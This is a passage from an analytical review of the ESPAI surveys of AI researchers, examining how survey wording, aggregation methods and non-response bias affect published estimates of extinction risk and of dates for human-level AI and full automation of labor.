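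People leaving the 2022 survey early may explain some of the ten-point fall. Only 559 of that year's 738 respondents answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the other 179 had all answered below 10%, the 2022 share would have been 36%, slightly under the 2023 figure. That assumption is extreme, but if the people who left were even somewhat less worried than those who stayed, the true fall was smaller.

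#### The rise in 2024

The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this overstates the change in opinion. In 2023, at least half of respondents answered 5% or less and 47% answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% answered in between. The median would therefore jump from 5% to 10% once a few percent of respondents raised their answers.

The other measures rose much less. The mean on the general question rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. With the three extinction versions combined, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance in samples of this size. This comparison assumes that the software assigned people to the three versions in roughly the same proportions in 2023 and 2024. Researchers probably became slightly more worried during 2024.

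### Why the loss-of-control question has a higher median

Humans can fail to control an AI system that then causes extinction only if AI causes extinction. Anyone with consistent beliefs must therefore satisfy

P(catastrophe through loss of control) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI advances by any route)

In both 2022 and 2023, the median probability of extinction or a comparable outcome was 10% when the question specified loss of control and 5% when it asked about AI in general. The general question includes loss of control, so its probability should be at least as high. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the two groups were random samples of the same population, so their answers should have followed this order apart from random error.

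Random error could explain the 2023 result. The shares of respondents who answered 10% or more differ by only four points (51% and 47%), and chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. The medians differ by a factor of two because the middle respondent falls on 10% in one group and on 5% in the other, and the 2024 median jumped for the same reason. The groups came out in the same order in 2022, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation, although only 149 and 162 people answered that year.

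If the difference is real, it may be because some respondents read the loss-of-control question as asking how likely catastrophe is once control is lost. For a researcher who sees a 20% chance that people lose control of advanced AI, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do, the intended answer is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The same researcher would answer 50% under the conditional reading.

The loss-of-control question also includes a way AI could end humanity. A researcher answering the general question has to think of one, and may give a low number after failing to do so. When people judge a detailed scenario more probable than a broader event that includes it, psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

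The medians can't show whether the 5% for catastrophe in general is too low or the 10% for catastrophe through loss of control is too high. If respondents had a settled view that the chance of catastrophe through loss of control was 10%, their general estimate should be at least 10%, since it includes that case. If naming a cause inflated their answers, the 5% may be closer to what researchers think when no cause is suggested.

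Answers to the 100-year question are more logically consistent, since a catastrophe within a century cannot be more likely than one at any time. The share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more was six points lower for this question than for the general one, a gap that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The small gap suggests that respondents expect most of the risk to fall within the next hundred years.

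### "At least 10%" or "more than 10%"

The journal paper by Grace and colleagues is inconsistent about the threshold for the 2023 shares. The abstract uses "at least a 10% chance" and an appendix chart uses "10% or higher", but the section on extinction describes the same three figures (47%, 51% and 41%) as the shares of respondents who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance.

The 51% for the loss-of-control question must include respondents who answered exactly 10%. If 51% had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%, but the published median was 10%. The other two shares appear in the same chart, so they presumably include answers of exactly 10% too.

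In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. The share who put it above 10% is smaller, because many respondents answer exactly 10%. If 12% of respondents to the loss-of-control question did so, for example, only 39% would have given an answer above 10%, and it would be wrong to report that half of researchers see a risk greater than 10%.

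### What other surveys found

Grace and colleagues compare their results with those of several other surveys, but differences in the questions and participants could considerably affect the numbers.

The survey closest to ESPAI is the one Baobao Zhang's team ran in 2019. It went to 2,652 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in 2018, and 524 took part. Like ESPAI's respondents, they divided their probability among five outcomes of HLMI, and the median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%. ESPAI's median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, when it surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences. Zhang's team had reworded the definition of HLMI, so the difference may come from the two groups imagining different things. It may also be another effect of respondents giving round numbers.

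A 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues found that 36% of researchers in computational linguistics thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", while 64% disagreed. A nuclear war might leave billions of people alive, so this outcome is less extreme than the one in ESPAI. But the statement covers only harm from decisions made by AI, which seems to exclude a person using AI to design a virus. Respondents also judged whether the catastrophe was plausible rather than giving a probability, and researchers would differ on whether a 2% chance is plausible. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population, about 5%, took part.

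The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its 2022 forecasting tournament how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The participants included 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general.

| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
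| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The AI experts' 3% is broadly consistent with ESPAI's 5% for the next hundred years. The tournament had an earlier end date and counted only extinction, both of which should lower its estimates, and the AI experts' confidence interval includes 5%.

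The superforecasters' median is about an eighth of the AI experts' median and a thirteenth of ESPAI's. Much of the gap with ESPAI may come from the definition, because ESPAI's question also counts permanent disempowerment. A superforecaster who thought permanent disempowerment ten times as likely as extinction could answer 0.38% in the tournament and about 4% in ESPAI. The definition can't explain the gap with the AI experts, who answered the same question as the superforecasters.

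In 2023, the polling company Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". Of these, 72% were extremely or somewhat optimistic, and 17% were pessimistic. This optimism is compatible with the ESPAI results, because about half of the optimists in that survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Surveys with a lower threshold for catastrophe or a different kind of participant give much higher figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. But "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single very bad cyberattack could pass the financial threshold. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and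 After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event on the subject at Harvard answered an adapted version of ESPAI's general question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the ESPAI mean. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

Kauk put ESPAI's general question to 241 language models, and their median estimate was 10%. The middle 90% of estimates ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Of the accompanying explanations, 18% referred to experts, surveys, forecasters or the like, and Kauk thinks the estimates probably reflect published polls in the models' training data. A chatbot's answer of 10% is therefore not independent support for the researchers' figure.

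### Do people who expect an explosion see more risk?

The classical argument suggests that people who expect an intelligence explosion should give higher odds to an extremely bad outcome, because a fast explosion leaves less time to correct bad goals. But someone who expects an explosion may think it will bring rapid cures and great wealth, or that very capable systems will help to solve the control problem. That person could give high odds to an extremely good outcome and low odds to an extremely bad one.

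Grace and colleagues do not report how answers to the argument question relate to answers about catastrophe. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, concerns the forecasts of dates and does not measure this relationship either.

The published totals also don't show how much belief in the explosion argument overlaps with concern about extremely bad outcomes. In 2023, 53% of respondents gave the argument more than a 40% chance of being broadly correct, and 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. These totals would be the same if 72% of the first group and none of the other respondents saw that much risk, or if 81% of the other respondents and none of the first group did. The truth is surely somewhere between.

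The public data could help show whether respondents who think the intelligence explosion argument is probably correct are also more likely to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The 2023 survey put the question about the argument to 299 randomly chosen respondents, and about 290 of them should also have answered the question about long-run impact. Roughly 84 of these would have called the argument "likely" or "quite likely" to be correct, and 136 would have chosen one of the two lowest bands. With groups of this size, the shares giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% would have to differ by about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance. Adding the 2022 respondents would allow a finer comparison.

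In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers on how plausible it was that a system capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. The poll is small, and a "major risk" could mean much less than extinction. It also doesn't compare researchers who expect self-improvement with those who don't, so it can't show whether expecting it makes a major risk seem more likely to them.

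### Why the ratings cannot be multiplied into a risk

Multiplying the answers for each step can give a misleading estimate of the risk. For example, 50% for the explosion argument and 25% for systems that seek power, which is consistent with a median below even chance, multiply to 12.5%. That result does not by itself show that researchers who answer 5% on extinction have failed to think their views through.

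That calculation lacks a factor. ESPAI has no question on how likely a power-seeking system is to succeed, so 12.5% would at most be the chance of an explosion together with systems that try to gain power. It also treats the explosion as necessary, and a catastrophe could happen without one:

P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(no E) × P(C | no E)

A researcher might give an intelligence explosion a 20% chance, and a catastrophe a 15% chance if the explosion happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Their overall chance of a catastrophe is 3% + 4% = 7%. Multiplying the chance of an explosion by the chance of a catastrophe if one happens gives only the 3%, because it leaves out catastrophes that happen without an explosion.

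Even if every factor were known, multiplying the medians would not reliably give the median overall probability. The table shows two groups of three invented respondents, each of whom multiplies their own two probabilities correctly.

| Respondent | Chance of an explosion | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| B | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| C | 90% | 40% | 36% |
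| **Median of A, B and C** | 50% | 40% | 3% |
| D | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| E | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| F | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| **Median of D, E and F** | 20% | 30% | 20% |

For A, B and C, multiplying the medians gives 50% × 40% = 20%, almost seven times the true median of 3%. For D, E and F, it gives 6%, less than a third of the true median of 20%. Multiplying medians can therefore overestimate or underestimate the true median, and the size of the error depends on which combinations of views people hold.

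Averages fail in a more orderly way. For any group,

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance

The covariance is positive when people who give a higher chance of an explosion also tend to give a higher chance of catastrophe if one happens, and negative when they tend to give a lower one. Among A, B and C, the two means are 48% and 35%, which multiply to 17%. The true average is 14%, so the covariance is about −3 percentage points. Correcting the average this way would require ESPAI to ask the same people for both probabilities, but it has no question about the chance of catastrophe if an explosion happens.

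## How question wording changes the answers

A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked rather than what it is about. ESPAI can measure these effects because it randomly assigns respondents different versions of some questions. Large random groups should hold similar opinions, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

AI Impacts has run this test mostly on questions about dates, where the effects are large. In 2023, one change in the form of the question doubled the expected time until HLMI. AI Impacts has not run the test on the argument, acceleration or superiority questions, so the date results are the best available evidence of how much wording could change those answers.

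### Two ways to ask for a date

Half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities version of every date question, and the other half get the fixed-years version. For HLMI, the first group estimates the number of years until it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The second group estimates the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. For other milestones, the last deadline is 50 years. The 40-year deadline was a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

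Both versions ask for points on the same curve. Imagine a researcher who gets the fixed-probabilities version and answers 5, 20 and 50 years. Those were the median answers in 2023, according to Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts. A smooth curve drawn through her three answers gives her view for every other year as well. At 10, 20 and 40 years it gives 24%, 50% and 81%, so if her view is settled, she should give roughly those figures in the fixed-years version. The people who actually got that version answered very differently:

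| Years from 2023 | What the imaginary researcher should answer | Median answer of the fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 81% | 50% |

Researchers from the same population thus gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years in one version of the question and within 40 years in the other. Grace and colleagues compare the two groups' averaged curves instead of the raw medians and find the same twofold gap. The fixed-probabilities group (875 people) reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the fixed-years group (837 people) after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups.

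The fixed-years version also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and the pattern holds for less distant events too. For automating the work of a retail salesperson, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents expected a 50% chance by then.

It is unknown why the versions give different answers, and both explanations here are conjecture. The fixed-probabilities version may lead people to assume that HLMI will at some point be 90% likely. A sceptic has to type "never" to reject this, whereas in the fixed-years version she can enter a low number three times. People may also read the listed deadlines as a hint about what is near and what is far, and give 10 years a small probability because it comes first.

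Comparisons between rounds are safer than any single date, because each round used the same two versions of the question in equal shares. Grace and colleagues point out that even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The shift towards earlier dates was therefore real, but the published date moved by 13 years, which is less than the 17-year gap between the two versions.

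### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) is even larger. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Round | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024, as Portfolio reports | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

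The sources differ slightly on two of these dates. Grace and colleagues give 2136 for the 2016 FAOL forecast in their text but 2138 in a table. The later year matches *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on that round, which puts FAOL 122 years after 2016.

Grace and colleagues' paper gives the 2022 survey's HLMI forecast as 2060, while Portfolio's report on the 2024 round gives it as 2059. AI Impacts originally published the forecast as 36.6 years, which rounds to 2059 when counted from 2022. Counting 37 years from 2023 gives 2060, so the two dates may come from different starting points. The 2024 team may instead have recalculated the older result, since AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's open code for later rounds. His reanalysis covers only the 2023 data, so it can't show which explanation is right.

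By the surveys' own definitions, FAOL should not come later than HLMI. Suppose unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Any occupation is made up of tasks, so machines could also do any occupation. FAOL is even slightly easier to reach, since it requires only that such machines *could be built*, and some human tasks belong to no occupation at all. For any year *t*, a consistent respondent should therefore have

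P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*), at least approximately.

The forecasts differ in the opposite direction by more than half a century in every round. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expect a wait of several generations after AI does everything better than people. He suspected that they had chosen not to think about it too hard. Slow adoption could explain the wait only if many respondents ignored the instruction in both definitions to consider feasibility, not adoption.

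Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. In addition, respondents are told to make different assumptions for each question, and they answer different questions beforehand.

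Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. People answering about FAOL could allow for wars or collapses that halt research, which would push their dates back. In Adamczewski's rerun of the published method, FAOL has a 20% chance by 2051, while HLMI has slightly more than 50%. For disruption alone to account for this difference, respondents would have to think it about 60% likely that some disaster would keep machines from reaching a level they would otherwise have reached by 2051. Few people hold that view, so this instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

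The questions leading up to the FAOL question more likely explain its late forecasts. Respondents first forecast when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will be automated, and also name an occupation they expect to be among the last. Having just thought about the hardest case, they may then give a late date for all occupations together. In 2023 they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Many respondents apparently thought work like their own would be among the last to be automated.

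But the lead-up can't be the full explanation either. Grace and colleagues' chart of the 2023 forecasts places the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers later than HLMI, although HLMI machines would by definition be able to operate on patients and do AI research. Respondents seem to expect jobs to be automated later than tasks even when they consider one job at a time. Perhaps they read "every task" as a list of separate skills but think of a surgeon as a person responsible for a patient. This is a guess, and no version of the ESPAI questions would test it.

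Changing the definition of HLMI mattered much less than switching the question to occupations. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey, led by Baobao Zhang, that defined HLMI as machines able to do "every or almost every" task that humans can do currently. That definition is easier to meet than ESPAI's, yet the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, almost the same date as in the 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI. The comparison is loose because different people answered in different years.

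A third measure from ESPAI is closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. AI Impacts asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. At a constant rate, an area that covered a fifth of the distance in five years would take 25 years to cover all of it. The median projection was 19 years, against 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues call this a very rough estimate, since human-level performance in single areas is not the same as human-level performance at everything.

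### From individual answers to one date

Every date in the table comes from the gamma curves that the team fits to each person's three answers and then averages. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. The team picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors,

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

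where each p is a probability from the respondent and each q is the curve's value for the same year.

Adamczewski objects that this rule is too tolerant of errors near 0% and 100%. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of being reached within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The curve therefore cuts the chance that the milestone is not reached by then from one in ten to one in 5,000. When he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three answers, the combined forecast hardly changed, because the bad fits are a minority and their errors mostly cancel out in the average.

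A more serious problem is that the curves extend far beyond the answers. In 2023 the fixed-years group's median answers for FAOL were a 0% chance within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 94 years fits these figures almost perfectly, and it reaches 50% after about 158 years, in 2181. No one in that group answered a question about any year after 2073. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point 70 years away. The published FAOL date of 2116 therefore depends heavily on a part of the curve where half of the respondents gave no answers.

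Averaging probabilities instead of dates keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the result, which matters because the team recorded "never" in 2023 as 100 million years. The mean time until an even chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. About three "never" answers out of nearly 400 would be enough to produce a mean that large.

But averaging probabilities also affects the early and late ends of the forecast. Suppose one researcher is sure that HLMI will arrive by 2040 and another is sure that it won't arrive before 2200. Their average probability that HLMI will have arrived is 50% for every year between 2040 and 2200, although neither of them thinks the chance is 50% in any of those years. The average makes disagreement between people look like one person's uncertainty. A hopeful minority raises the average at the early end, and a sceptical minority lowers it at the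 late end.

| Forecast from the 2023 data, as recalculated by Adamczewski | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 comes more from the averaging method than from any respondent's forecast. If a fifth of respondents have curves that stay near zero for centuries, the average can't get much past 80% even when everyone else is certain. Adamczewski found that FAOL probabilities for the years around 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. Using the median respondent's probability for each year narrows the forecast at both ends, as the last row shows. He prefers the median, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

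Adamczewski is more confident about merging the two questions, because readers otherwise choose between them. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 results, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. A reader of these articles would learn that researchers expect human-level AI around 2047, but seldom that the same survey's date for FAOL, a nearly identical event, is in the next century. Adamczewski adds that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable", since so much of it depends on the form of the question.

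### What could move the explosion answers

The acceleration and superiority questions both use the fixed-years form, with deadlines 2 and 30 years after HLMI. For dates, that form gave forecasts twice as distant as the fixed-probabilities form. Curves fitted to the medians reached an even chance of dramatic acceleration after about nine and a half years, and of vastly better machines after 21. If the same factor applied here, the fixed-probabilities form would halve those times to roughly five and ten years. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because nobody knows whether the effect carries over from dates to the speed of progress. But a framing effect of the size ESPAI has already measured could shift the typical respondent from doubting a tenfold speed-up within five years to giving it even odds.

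Research on anchoring gives another reason for caution. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Deadlines in a questionnaire seem more meaningful than numbers from a wheel. A respondent could take "two years" to mean almost at once and "thirty years" to mean eventually, then choose one round number for unlikely and another for likely. The median answers on acceleration, 20% for two years and 80% for thirty, could come from respondents doing this or from respondents thinking carefully, and ESPAI can't show which.

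Müller and Bostrom's older survey used the same two deadlines, so it can't show how experts would answer if the deadlines were 5 and 15 years.

Grace and colleagues cite a finding from the Forecasting Research Institute that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of rare events. ESPAI respondents see no such examples before the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to these respondents, though their training in AI and quantitative work may make them less easily swayed.

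The long-run impact question raises a separate problem, which psychologists call partition dependence. People who divide probability among listed categories tend to start from an even split and adjust too little, so the number of categories affects their answers. With five outcomes, an even split is 20% each, and in 2023 the average answers for four of the five were between 18% and 29%. The average for "extremely bad" was 9%, well below an even split, but it may still be higher than respondents really believe.

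A simple version of the idea makes the stated probability a blend:

stated = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × real opinion

Here n is the number of categories and w is the pull of the even split. The general extinction question has in effect two categories, since the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so an even split would be 50%. Its average answer in 2023 was 16.2%. If the same real opinion lay behind both questions, the two averages would imply w = 0.24 and a real opinion of about 5.5%:

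0.24 × 20% + 0.76 × 5.5% ≈ 9%

0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 5.5% ≈ 16.2%

A moderate pull towards the even split could thus account for the whole difference between the two questions, in which case both would overstate the average risk that researchers perceive. The evidence for this is weak, because two unknowns can usually fit two numbers, and because the questions describe different outcomes, with only one explicitly including disempowerment. Partition dependence also can't explain why the average for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, since the five categories have stayed the same since 2016.

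The questions respondents had just answered may affect their answers to the argument question, along with its one-sided text and preset bands. The lead-up to the FAOL question, for example, may be part of the reason for its late dates. But the medians of the three explosion questions stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, even though AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questionnaire. This suggests that the placement of these questions has little effect on the typical answer.

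Not every change of wording matters. The extra example about bias in AI models, for instance, made no significant difference to how much priority respondents wanted for safety research. People already have opinions about whether society should do more of something, but they probably have none about the pace of technology two years after an event that may be decades away, so they have to construct a number on the spot. If so, the acceleration and superiority questions should be closer to the date questions than to the safety question in their sensitivity to wording, though this is again an inference.

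AI Impacts could easily test whether the framing changes answers to the acceleration question, because its software already splits respondents into one half that is given fixed years and another that is given fixed probabilities. The fixed-probabilities half would estimate how many years after HLMI a tenfold acceleration becomes 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The acceleration question had 298 answers in 2023, so each half would have about 150 people, which should be enough to detect a twofold difference like the one for HLMI.

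## Who answered, and how good their forecasts have been

Readers use ESPAI's results to learn what AI researchers think and to judge what will happen. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried the field is. Even if the results describe the field's opinion correctly, they could be a bad guide to the future, because researchers may be poor forecasters.

### Did worried researchers reply more often?

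In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter posting as lilly, who has conducted surveys, made a detailed case for non-response bias. Lilly argued that many AI researchers don't worry much about AI risk, may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. They noted that the medical journal JAMA asks for response rates above 60% and the BMJ above 65%, while ESPAI's 2023 rate was 15% despite a $50 payment. A computer science professor who takes AI risk seriously had also told lilly that the results didn't match the level of concern among colleagues.

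Grace and colleagues reply that such rates are normal. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, and on that basis expect about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be heavily biased. A better way to judge bias is to look at what people knew when they decided whether to take part.

The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it linked to earlier surveys and named some of the team and their affiliations, so a curious recipient could have worked out more. According to Grace and colleagues, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them left without answering anything. Those 492 could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentions extinction. If all of them left because they thought the risk was negligible, counting them would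 lower the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance from 57.8% to about 49%, and the median would be just under 5%. This is an extreme assumption, since some of them must have left for ordinary reasons such as lack of time.

Payment should reduce the bias, because it attracts people with no interest in the subject. The team estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 was generous. Lilly suggested offering $100 to a smaller sample. Grace answered that AI Impacts had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate", but she gave no figures.

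In 2022 Grace also varied the affiliations on the invitation, listing combinations of Oxford University, AI Impacts and two institutes known for work on AI risk, or none. She saw no systematic difference in response rates, but calls this far from a careful experiment because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

### What the checks can detect

AI Impacts published its FAQ on the survey's methods in October 2025, after the 2023 results drew these criticisms. The FAQ relies partly on the journal paper's comparison of random samples of 369 people who replied and 589 who did not, which used public information about them. The table shows the response rates and each group's answers.

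| Group | How often they replied | How their answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median extinction risk of 5%, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 57.8% overall |
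| Researchers from Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average | Median extinction risk of 10%, against 5% for Europe and North America |

A group's low response rate distorts the results only if its members hold different views from other respondents. Industry researchers were clearly underrepresented, but their median matched that of academics. Researchers from Asia were also underrepresented and were more worried than average, so correcting for their low response rate would raise the estimate of risk.

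Concern fell with time in the field. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance was 54% among people with five or more years in their field, 51% among those with ten or more, and 48% among those with 20 or more, so the median in the last group was below 5%. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference, which is true when seniority is measured by citations but not by years in the field.

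The survey added four venues to the original two, NeurIPS and ICML. Respondents from the original venues and those from the added ones gave dates for HLMI about three months apart, and dates for full automation of labor about six years apart. Adding the venues therefore did not change the results much. But people from all six venues received the same invitation, and a bias in who accepted it could have affected them equally.

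AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% answered "a great deal", which is a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. AI Impacts argues that someone who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it. The matching medians are therefore good evidence that committed safety researchers did not produce the overall 5% figure. Among people who had thought about the subject a lot, the median was 9%.

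One table in the journal paper suggests a much bigger gap, but it appears to contain an error. In that table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. Another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which means at most half of them gave a chance above 5%. Unless the two tables define the groups very differently, the 71% figure is not reliable evidence.

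These checks can't detect a difference in attitude that isn't tied to a trait the team recorded. Two professors might have the same nationality, citations and publication venues, and have both thought little about superhuman machines. One considers speculation about the future of AI a waste of time and deletes the survey invitation, while the other enjoys such speculation and replies. If people like the second professor also tend to give higher odds of catastrophe, the survey will overstate the field's concern and the checks won't show it.

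In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people who declined its survey could explain why. Of the nearly 18,000 people who didn't take part, 12 used it. Two of them said that, among other reasons, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected the research to have, like campaigns to slow AI down. So some sceptics do refuse partly because of their views, but 12 answers are too few to tell how many.

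### How low the field's median could be

A 15% response rate alone puts little limit on what the field's median could be. If everyone who did not reply in 2023 would have answered 0%, the median for the whole field would be 0%. A useful bound requires an assumption about how much more likely worried researchers were to reply.

Suppose that a share *s* of respondents gave at least a certain probability, and that such researchers were *k* times as likely to reply as the others. The share in the whole field is then

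p = s / [s + k × (1 − s)]

In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The field as a whole could be evenly split on this if the more worried researchers were about 1.37 times as likely to respond, for example if 17.3% of them replied and 12.7% of the less worried ones did. If the difference were any larger, the field's median would be below 5%. A difference of this size would be hard to notice, and it is smaller than the gap in response rates between academia and industry.

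If the more worried half of the field was three times as likely to reply as the other half, a quarter of the respondents would come from the less worried half, and the field's true median would be the 25th percentile of the published answers. With a response rate of 10%, this would require 15% of the more worried half to reply and 5% of the other half. For 2024, *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, gives a 25th percentile of 1%, a median of 10% and a 75th percentile of 25%. The field's true median would then be 1%. If the less worried half was instead three times as likely to reply, it would be 25%.

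The share of researchers who see a substantial risk is more robust. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%. The next table applies the formula to that figure, using an overall response rate of 15%.

| How much likelier worried researchers were to reply | Response rate of worried researchers | Response rate of the others | Share of the field giving at least 10% |
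|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 15% | 15% | 47% |
| 1.5 times | 19% | 13% | 37% |
| 2 times | 23% | 11% | 31% |
| 3 times | 31% | 10% | 23% |

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did a similar calculation in reply to lilly. He thought a threefold difference was implausible because the invitation was so vague, and that even a twofold one would be surprising. He considered 1.5 more realistic, since the largest differences between demographic groups were about that size. At 1.5, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome would be slightly below 5%, and more than a third of the field would still put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Even with a threefold difference, nearly a quarter would.

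### Researchers at frontier companies

The 2024 round probably has too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced AI. Portfolio reports that the survey team attributes this to these companies publishing less and less at the six venues from which AI Impacts takes its mailing list. Higher payments or reminders would not help, because researchers who no longer publish there are never invited. Reweighting industry respondents would not fully solve the problem either, because "industry" also includes firms that only apply AI.

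The missing researchers would probably raise the estimates for an intelligence explosion, since company researchers were less sceptical of it than academics in the interviews by Field and colleagues. Of the 25 people interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, the researchers AI Impacts can reach will know less and less about the best systems.

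The effect on the extinction figures is harder to predict. Some company researchers have given high numbers in public. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania reports that in interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, one person put the chance of extinction at about half and another at at least 10%. But the nonprofit that recorded the interviews found people through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented.

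The size of the missing group limits how much it can change the result. If it were a tenth as large as the 2024 sample, and every member put the risk at 10% or more, the share of researchers who did so would rise from 51% to 55%. This calculation is about the typical researcher's opinion. The sample has too few company researchers to show their views separately, which matters to anyone who thinks they are better informed.

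### Researchers as forecasters

Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and cite studies in which specialists forecast poorly in their own subjects. Respondents' answers to many questions are so far apart that only a few can be close to the truth, and the dates they predict depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues add that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers are among the best placed to make such guesses.

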